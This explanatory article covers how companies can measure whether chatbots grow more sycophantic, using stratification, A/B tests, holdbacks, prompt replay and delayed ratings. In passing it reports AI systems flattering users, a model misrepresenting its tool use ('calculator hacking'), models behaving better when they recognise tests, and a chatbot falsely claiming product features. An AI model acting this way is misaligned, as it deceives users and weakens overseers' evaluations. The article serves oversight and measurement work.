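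A stable user mix doesn't rule out growing sycophancy. *Stay or Stray* (2026) studies recommender systems with two groups of users and shows that a system can keep both groups if it can reliably tell them apart. Similarly, a chatbot that learned to flatter only the users who want flattery might keep all its users. The paper uses mathematical models, so it shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

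A company should check simpler explanations before attributing a change in who stays to flattery. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found that apparent changes in polarisation on Reddit came from which users remained, not from users changing their opinions. The users who remained were mainly the more active ones. Among users with the same level of activity and connections with other users, polarisation had no significant association with staying. If people with personal problems use a chatbot more often, they may also stay longer whether or not it flatters them.

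### Adjusting for a consequence

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for variables that the treatment affects "almost always a bad idea". Statisticians call the resulting error post-treatment bias. Part of the error is that the adjustment removes any effect the treatment has through the variable, like the 2 points from the changed mix in the first example. Removing that effect is harmless if the company wants the fixed-mix effect and reports it as such.

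Adjustment can also make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a company sorts conversations by their main subject, judged from the whole transcript. In each period, 2,000 conversations open with a technical question. Half are with trusting users, who approve of 90% of their conversations, and half are with sceptical users, who approve of 60%. With the old version, 400 conversations with trusting users and 100 with sceptical users turn personal. The new version asks more about people's feelings, so 700 conversations with trusting users and 300 with sceptical users turn personal. Each user remains as likely to approve as before.

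| | Turned personal | Approval | Stayed technical | Approval | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 500 | 84% | 1,500 | 72% | 75% |
| New version | 1,000 | 81% | 1,000 | 69% | 75% |

Overall approval is unchanged, but approval falls by 3 points in both strata, so standardisation gives a 3-point fall with any reference mix. The 500 extra conversations that turn personal have 78% approval, which is below the average for conversations that already turned personal and above the average for those that used to stay technical. Moving them from the technical stratum to the personal one therefore lowers both averages. If flattery had also raised everyone's approval by 3 points, the stratified comparison would have shown no change.

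This is collider bias, which arises from comparing groups whose membership depends on both the treatment (here, the version) and another cause of the outcome (here, how trusting the user is). It can occur even in a randomised trial. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* gives a medical example in which a treatment has no effect on anyone's risk of a heart attack. Yet among patients who develop kidney failure, treated and untreated patients have heart attack rates that differ by 6 percentage points. The treatment prevents some kidney failure, so the treated patients who still develop it are not comparable to the untreated patients who do.

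Comparing only the users who stayed has the same problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that if a treatment saves more weak patients, the survivors in the treated group include more weak people. Similarly, a better version of a chatbot can lower approval among active users because some dissatisfied users who would have left now stay.

The company would like to compare satisfaction with the two versions among people who would have stayed with either. It can't identify these people directly, because it sees what each person does with only one version at a time. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) describes conditions under which some effects of this kind can be estimated. One is that the treatment (here, the version) affects the later event (staying) through a mechanism independent of those involving other causes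 of the outcome (satisfaction). This seems unlikely to hold for flattery, since a desire for validation probably influences both whether people stay and how they rate the answers.

### Using what was known before the reply

The company should build both strata and weights using only what it knew before the model replied. This includes the first message, account details and the user's history up to the release date. For example, the company can group people by how many of their conversations were personal in the month before the release, but not in the month after it. It should not use conversation length, the subject of the whole transcript or how often people have returned since the release.

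Li and colleagues followed this rule when they examined first sessions. They classified each session by its opening message, which the user wrote before seeing the assigned persona, and found no significant difference in openings between the two groups. They decided against classifying sessions by their most common purpose because the persona could have affected it.

The researchers labelled later sessions both by their most common purpose and by their opening. The two labels agreed in 94% of cases, but the warm persona increased the number of social sessions by 56% under the first label and by 49% under the second. One would expect this gap if the persona also drew some conversations towards socialising after they had begun, though the difference could be chance.

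Opening messages can be hard to classify. In a check of 1,600 first sessions, the labels matched human judgments in 84% of cases, and most disagreements involved brief, ambiguous or mixed openings. The error rate was almost the same for both personas, which makes it less likely that errors created the differences between them. A message like "hi, can you help?" contains almost no information about the user, so the user's history before the release may be a better guide.

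Conversations in the same stratum can still come from different people. In the first example, the share of personal conversations rose from 40% to 50%, so a fifth of them were additional. If the people behind these came because they enjoyed the flattery and approved 95% of the time, approval in the rest would be 88.75%, not 90%. With the old mix of conversations, the effect would then be 1.5 points instead of 2. Separating established users from people who signed up after the release helps, and it's safest to report the newcomers' results separately because the release may be why they signed up.

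### What users learned from earlier versions

The model's behaviour can affect even the first message of a session, because returning users have seen its earlier replies. In the experiment on Agnes AI, only the opening of a user's first session came before any effect of the persona.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed the opening prompts of about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 WildChat users. They separated what users asked for from how they phrased it, and found that users settled on a limited set of phrasings within a few conversations. Phrasings users had tried early recurred 5 to 50 times more often. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again.

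These data are observational, and people chose when to switch models. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,893 people to image generators without telling them which one they had. Participants had up to 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture. Those using DALL-E 3 came closer than those using the older DALL-E 2.

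The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from DALL-E 3 users writing different prompts. The split is nearly even, as in the first table, where the new version added 2 points with the old conversations and the changed conversations added another 2. The study measured how closely the images matched, so the proportions don't carry over to satisfaction with a chatbot. But the result shows that a model can change what people type within half an hour.

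A user who has learned that a chatbot answers "Am I overreacting?" with comfort may ask it more such questions after the next update. Analysts who stratify by the first message then treat these questions as an outside influence, although an earlier version encouraged them. Using the user's history from before the release doesn't solve this, because earlier versions partly shaped that history too. New users' first messages are the least affected, but these users may have used another chatbot or signed up because they heard this one was kind.

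### Experience, date and sign-up

The effect of experience on approval is hard to separate from the effects of calendar time and sign-up group, because time since sign-up equals today's date minus the sign-up date. This makes it hard for a company to measure how approval changes with experience and subtract that from the trend. Researchers who study populations face the same problem with age in place of experience, and call it the age-period-cohort problem.

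Suppose approval develops as follows:

| Signed up in | Approval in January | Approval in February | Approval in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| February | | 77% | 78% |
| March | | | 78% |

The model may have become more pleasing by 1 point a month. But several other explanations fit every number in the table equally well:

| Explanation | Each month of experience | Each calendar month | Each month of later sign-up |
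|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model changed | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Only the users changed | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Both changed | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Users hid part of the model's change | −1 | +2 | −1 |

In the last row, the model becomes more pleasing twice as fast, but people like it less as the novelty fades, and each new group of users is harder to please. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) sets out the algebra. If $E$ is experience, $T$ the date and $S$ the sign-up date, then $E - T + S = 0$. Adding any multiple of this expression to a model of approval changes the three slopes but none of the predictions, so more users or more months of data would not determine the slopes. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) acknowledges that no general solution exists.

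The problem affects only straight-line trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) shows that the data can identify departures from a straight line. If approval jumps in the week of a release among users from every sign-up date, no steady trend in experience or sign-up date can explain the jump. Sycophancy that grows slightly with each of many small updates is much harder to detect, because it looks like a steady trend.

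A difference between sign-up groups may not come from the kind of people who signed up. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that newer groups of users typically send longer prompts. But those groups also wrote their prompts later in the year and with less experience, either of which could explain the difference.

Assumptions can narrow the possibilities. In the example, each group's approval rises by 1 point a month, which is the sum of the effects of experience and calendar time. If the company is confident that experience adds between 0 and 0.3 points a month, it can infer that calendar time adds between 0.7 and 1. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) similarly assumes that exclusion rises with age, falls over time and is lower for people born later, then reports the range of trends that satisfy all three conditions.

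It is unclear whether people rate a chatbot higher or lower as they gain experience with it. Ratings of the older chatbot Mitsuku fell over three weeks. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which kept the same model throughout, people felt slightly more understood over time, but other measures stayed flat or declined a little.

Software often gets a single answer by assuming that two neighbouring groups are alike, and the choice of groups can determine the result. An analyst who assumes that people who signed up in January and February are alike will attribute the whole rise in the example to calendar time, while one who assumes that the two calendar months had the same effect will attribute all of it to the users. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) therefore says that such assumptions should rest on theory.

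Treating the three effects as separate and adding them up may also be wrong. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues for treating a cohort effect as an interaction, meaning that the effect of a period depends on people's age at the time. On a chatbot, people who signed up when the model was especially warm may dislike a cooler update that others welcome. Aubakirova and Midha found that some early groups of users stayed with a model long after newer ones appeared, and that some users who left a model later returned. A single linear trend across sign-up dates would miss both patterns.

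Data from overlapping versions is more useful than any of these assumptions. If people who signed up in the same month use different versions on the same day, a difference in their approval can't be due to the date, when they signed up or how long they have been users. An old version that stays available and unchanged also shows how approval changes without updates. If approval within each sign-up group rises by 0.4 points a month on the unchanged version and by 1 point on the updated one, the updates account for 0.6 points a month, provided that similar people use both.

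That condition often fails when users choose for themselves. WildChat offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 side by side for several months, but the people who switched to GPT-4 may have been more curious or had harder tasks. A staggered rollout avoids this choice, but if the phone app gets the update two weeks before the website, comparing the versions also means comparing phone users with website users. Keeping a randomly chosen holdback group on the old version avoids both problems.

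## Experiments and replayed prompts that hold the mix fixed

Stratification and reweighting can correct only for features that a company has recorded, while random assignment also accounts for unrecorded ones. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to two versions of the model and runs both over the same days. On average, the two groups then have the same mix of people and requests, and a holiday or an advertising campaign affects both alike.

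Chance still leaves small differences in the mix. If each version gets 10,000 ratings and about 40% of them are for personal conversations, the personal shares of the two groups will typically differ by about 0.7 percentage points. With a 15-point gap in approval between personal and technical conversations, that difference changes overall approval by only about 0.1 points.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft runs such tests. Each user gets the same version on every visit. If the group sizes clearly differ from the plan, there is probably a bug. For example, when 100,000 users are meant to be split equally, the larger group will almost never exceed 50,500. Kohavi and colleagues also recommend continuously running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. About 5% of these should show a significant difference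 at the usual 95% confidence level, and a much higher rate means that the testing system is faulty.

Few users rate answers, so even a simple test needs a lot of traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point rise from 76% approval, a company needs about 29,000 ratings for each version. If users rate 0.1% of answers, roughly the rate on ChatGPT, that means about 29 million answers per version.

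The result includes any change the new version causes in what people ask, and it applies to the users and requests of those weeks. A version that does well in July may do worse when students return.

### When a fair test favours sycophancy

Users may prefer the more sycophantic version, as they seem to have done in OpenAI's test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar preference in everyday tasks. Participants rated their satisfaction with an ordinary assistant at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for one with an objective persona. The ordinary assistant was already substantially sycophantic, and participants were not significantly more or less satisfied with two deliberately sycophantic personas. If deployed chatbots are similar, an A/B test might show little change in approval when a model becomes more flattering, but a clear drop when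 it becomes less flattering.

Usage can be just as misleading. In one of Microsoft's experiments on its search engine, Bing, a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors. For a chatbot, the equivalent is

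$$\text{messages} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{conversations}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{messages}}{\text{conversation}}$$

The experiment fixes the number of users. Kohavi and colleagues recommend aiming for more sessions per user, since satisfied people should come back more often, and fewer queries per session, as long as people complete their tasks. Suppose a new chatbot version makes more mistakes, and the average user goes from 5 conversations of 4 messages to 4.5 conversations of 5 messages. Messages per user rise from 20 to 22.5, but the drop in conversations per user shows that the new version is worse.

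This criterion would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because users in that test reportedly returned more often. Flattery can raise approval, message counts and return rates together, so an A/B test also needs a direct measure of sycophancy, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good. It planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers may well notice problems that don't show up in the metrics, but they are not a random sample, so the company can't compare their approval rate with everyone else's.

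### Slow effects and small gains

Many effects take longer to appear than a short test lasts, as the warm persona's growing effect on Agnes AI users suggests. But an apparent trend in the first few days is poor evidence of a slow effect. Kohavi and colleagues show an experiment whose cumulative result climbed for four days and seemed about to turn positive, and they warn that such trends are often expected even when users' reactions aren't changing. Each cumulative figure includes all the earlier days, so an unusual first day can create an apparent trend as it averages out.

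Running a test for longer doesn't always make it more precise. For several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval for the percentage change did not shrink over time. One possible reason is that the gap between heavy and light users' totals grows every week.

*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists further problems, including unstable browser cookies and survivorship bias. If a site recognises people only by a cookie, anyone who deletes it may end up in the other group. Assigning accounts instead of browsers to groups mostly avoids this. Survivorship bias is harder to avoid, because users may leave the two versions at different rates.

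Suppose each version starts with 1,000 users, half of whom like flattery. Of the active users who like flattery, 85% are satisfied with either version, compared with 65% of the others. The new version keeps more of the first group and fewer of the second:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Still active, like flattery | 450 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Still active, others | 450 of 500 | 375 of 500 |
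| Satisfaction among active users | 75% | 76.2% |
| Satisfied active users per 1,000 assigned | 675 | about 648 |

If a new version drives away dissatisfied users, average satisfaction among the remaining users rises even though nobody likes the chatbot more. Counting everyone the company originally assigned to each version, including those who left, shows that the new version does worse.

Small changes can also add up to a large one. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it often tested many minor adjustments separately before combining them. Suppose each of ten updates raises the share of sycophantic answers by 0.3 percentage points, starting from 5%. With 10,000 graded answers per version, the standard error of each comparison is about 0.3 points, so most of the ten increases will not be statistically significant. Together, the updates raise the share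 to 8%, and comparing the first and last versions would easily detect that increase.

### Holdback groups

A company can make that comparison with a holdback group, a random 1% of users who stay on the old version for, say, six months while everyone else gets each update. The company must also add new users to the group at random, or it will soon contain only established users.

Holdback users go without improvements, and some may move to a competitor. The company has to keep an old model running. It also can't leave known dangers unfixed, and if it applies an urgent safety change to both groups, the comparison no longer measures the effect of that change. A small holdback also gives less precise estimates. On a product with 2 million ratings a month, a 1% holdback provides 20,000 ratings, so its approval rate has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

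Ending the holdback helps separate the effect of the new version itself from the effect of long exposure to it. Suppose approval is 76% in the holdback and 80% among everyone else, and the company then moves the holdback to the new version. If approval in the holdback rises to 78% at once, the version itself accounts for 2 points of the gap. The other 2 points come from six months of exposure to the new version, which may have changed what people ask or who stayed. A brief reaction to the switch could distort these estimates, so the company should keep comparing the two groups for a few weeks.

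Unofficial Google Data Science's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) recommends a similar "post-period" for measuring how people's responses to search ads change with experience, but the results arrive only after the treatment ends, which can take several months. To get them sooner, Google runs a second experiment with the same treatment but assigns people afresh every day. People in that experiment have less continuous exposure, so comparing them with the permanently treated group shows the effect of experience while the test is still running. Testing a chatbot's personality this way would make it change from day to day for the same person, which could itself annoy people.

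Old experiments can also affect new ones. When Kohavi and colleagues reran an experiment with surprising results, many of the effects disappeared. One problem they investigated was carryover, an earlier treatment's lasting effect on users. People who have spent months with a flattering version of a chatbot may keep asking for reassurance, so a company should randomly assign them to groups in its next test.

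### Replaying prompts from two periods

Replay can separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts without exposing anyone to a new version. The company draws a random sample of prompts from each of two periods, runs both versions on both samples, and has the same judge, usually a language model, mark the sycophantic answers. Suppose the sycophancy rates are:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
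|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 8% |
| New model | 7% | 11% |

With the old model, the change in prompts raises the rate by 3 points. On the old prompts, the change of model raises it by 2 points. Together these would give 10%, but the new model reaches 11% on the new prompts. The extra point is the interaction:

$$11 - 8 - 7 + 5 = 1$$

The interaction arises because the new model raises the sycophancy rate by 3 points on the new prompts and 2 points on the old ones. The relative increases are similar, at 37.5% on the new prompts and 40% on the old. The new prompts may provoke more sycophancy from any model, so a similar relative increase amounts to more points.

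An interaction this small takes large samples to detect. If all the answers are independent, 2,000 prompts from each period give the interaction a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with about 0.8 for the other two effects. With 20,000 prompts from each period, the interaction's standard error falls to about 0.4. The comparison between models is probably more precise than this, because both versions answer the same prompts and some of the random variation cancels out.

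If the company has retired the old model, it can't test how that model would answer the new prompts. But if it has kept the old model's answers to the old prompts, it can still split the 6-point rise into 2 points for the model (from 5% to 7%) and 4 for the prompts (from 7% to 11%). The interaction then counts as part of the mix effect. A company that keeps dated versions of its models can run old and new versions on the same prompts. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model on the same test sets.

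### OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI tested replay on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 reasoning models, from August 2025 to March 2026, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a newer model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates in real traffic after the newer model's release.

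They also had GPT-5.4 answer replayed prompts from its own period. Comparing these answers with its answers to prompts from GPT-5.2's period isolates the mix effect, as in one row of the table above. Comparing them with GPT-5.4's real answers shows how much the replay setup changes the model's behaviour.

The change in prompts mattered less than the researchers expected. On its own, it would have made forecasts wrong by at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from the replay setup. For example, replay predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The two sets of prompts were only about two to three months apart, so the change in prompts could have a larger effect over a longer gap.

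When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But its forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were no more accurate on average than assuming no change from GPT-5.2.

Sycophancy was not one of the 20 categories. The closest were emotional reliance, which means encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot, and mental health, which means reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs:

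| Cases per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Replay predicted that both rates would fall slightly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but both rose. A company relying on replay would have missed a 2.5-fold rise in emotional reliance. This suggests that replay may also miss increases in sycophancy, although OpenAI has since fixed what the researchers suspect was the main fault in the replay setup.

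Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates varied over time while the same model was in service. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Users' prompts may have changed during those weeks, but the system prompt also changed, and the data can't be used to separate their effects.

Models often recognise specially written tests and may behave better than usual on them. Replay reduces this problem. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations. OpenAI still considers traditional evaluations better for covering rare but severe risks.

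### What replay leaves out

Nobody reads a replayed answer as a user, so replay can't measure approval, retention or a change in what people ask next.

Later messages in a conversation also depend on earlier replies. When a new model continues an old conversation, the history contains the old model's answers. If those answers were full of praise, the new model may copy their tone, and the judge will count the resulting flattery against it. Replaying only first messages avoids this but leaves out cases where a model gives way after a user pushes back. The company can have another language model play the user for several turns, but that model may not react as a person would. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

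Replaying prompts without the information a chatbot has stored about each user may also make a model look less sycophantic than it is for some people. OpenAI found that this information can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Lambert points out that features tailored to each user are extremely hard to test, because a company would need artificial users who cover the whole range of normal use.

Tools are easier to imitate. In a test on coding work by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the results that tools would have returned. Another model then tried to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated record. At first, it wrongly chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original conversation, the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network access, the other model chose wrongly 49.5% of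 the time, close to guessing.

The stored prompts may not represent all the traffic either. OpenAI's sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and people who had opted out of sharing their data for model improvement. If people use temporary chats for their most private questions, replay misses some of the conversations where flattery does the most harm. Deletion rules can also remove old prompts before anyone thinks of replaying them. A company that expects this can grade a sample before deletion and keep only the rates, but it can't run a later model or a better judge on the deleted prompts.

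Public chat collections last longer but go out of date. OpenAI used five recent models to regenerate answers to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. It warns that such old, voluntarily shared chats may not reveal the same failures as current private ones. In Williams and colleagues' study, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic.

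### Keeping the judge the same

A change in the judge can look like a change in the model. Suppose 5% of answers are sycophantic, and a judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The measured rate is then 5.9%. If an update to the judge raises its false alarm rate to 4%, the measured rate rises to 7.8% for the same answers.

The company should therefore store the answers and regrade them all whenever the judge changes. OpenAI had changed its graders since the release of GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues used recomputed GPT-5 scores to compare that model with later ones on traditional tests. It also helps to have the judge regrade a small set of human-labeled answers each month. If its verdicts on that set change, the judge has changed, even if its supplier hasn't announced an update.

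A fixed judge can still distort the table of sycophancy rates if it is stricter on some topics than others, because part of the 3-point mix effect may then come from the judge. To check this, people can label some answers from each of the four cells without knowing which model wrote them or the date of the prompt.

### Following the same users

A fixed panel is a group of people whose ratings the company collects repeatedly. It prevents newcomers from changing the average, and it can measure changes more precisely than drawing new people each time, because lasting differences between people cancel out. If panelists' ratings in two different months have a correlation of 0.6, the panel needs only 40% as many people as new samples would for the same precision.

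A panel doesn't hold the prompts fixed, since established users also change what they ask. The company can give members the same set of questions every month, but they may react differently to an assigned question than to a problem of their own. Members also gain experience, and some drop out.

Randomly assigning panel members to two versions of a chatbot keeps growing experience from distorting the comparison, since both groups gain it equally, provided that similar people drop out of both. Ibrahim and colleagues used this design in their three-week trial, which also had a group without any chatbot. The sycophantic version's effect on how inclined people were to ask the chatbot for advice appeared early and lasted throughout. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the effect, while greater certainty did not explain it. A company that surveys a panel could therefore learn more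 from asking whether people feel understood than from adding another question about general satisfaction. This suggestion is tentative, because it rests on one trial and people who feel understood may differ in other ways.

### Asking again after a delay

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on these short-term preferences may be a weakness of current methods, but add that people may also have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant.

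To separate a momentary reaction from a later judgment, a company can ask about the same answer twice. It picks conversations at random from both groups of an A/B test, asks for a rating at once, and asks again two weeks later with the conversation on screen. The results might be:

| | Satisfied at once | Satisfied two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 76% |
| New version | 85% | 72% |

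The new version leads by 5 points at first and trails by 4 later. Satisfaction with the old version also falls, so the company should measure how much further it falls with the new one, which is 9 points here. Asking some people for a rating only after two weeks would show whether giving a first rating influences the second.

The second survey should also ask what people did with the advice, because someone who has acted on it has more to judge it by than someone who only read it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites a 2025 finding by Luettgau and colleagues that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

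In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of rating by simulating what happened after the conversation. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who couldn't see all the features of three products. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product was suitable scored 0.8.

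When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings that raters gave before they knew the outcome, satisfaction rose steadily, but the customers' average score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When the raters learned how the purchase had turned out before rating, satisfaction and the customers' scores both rose.

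A language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes in these experiments, so the results show how the two kinds of rating can diverge, but not how often they do on a real chatbot. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with human participants, and the chatbot trained on the later ratings improved both their satisfaction and their decisions.

The second rating is unusually informative in shopping, because a customer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. But if a chatbot wrongly assures a user that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, the user may still believe it two weeks later and give the same high rating.
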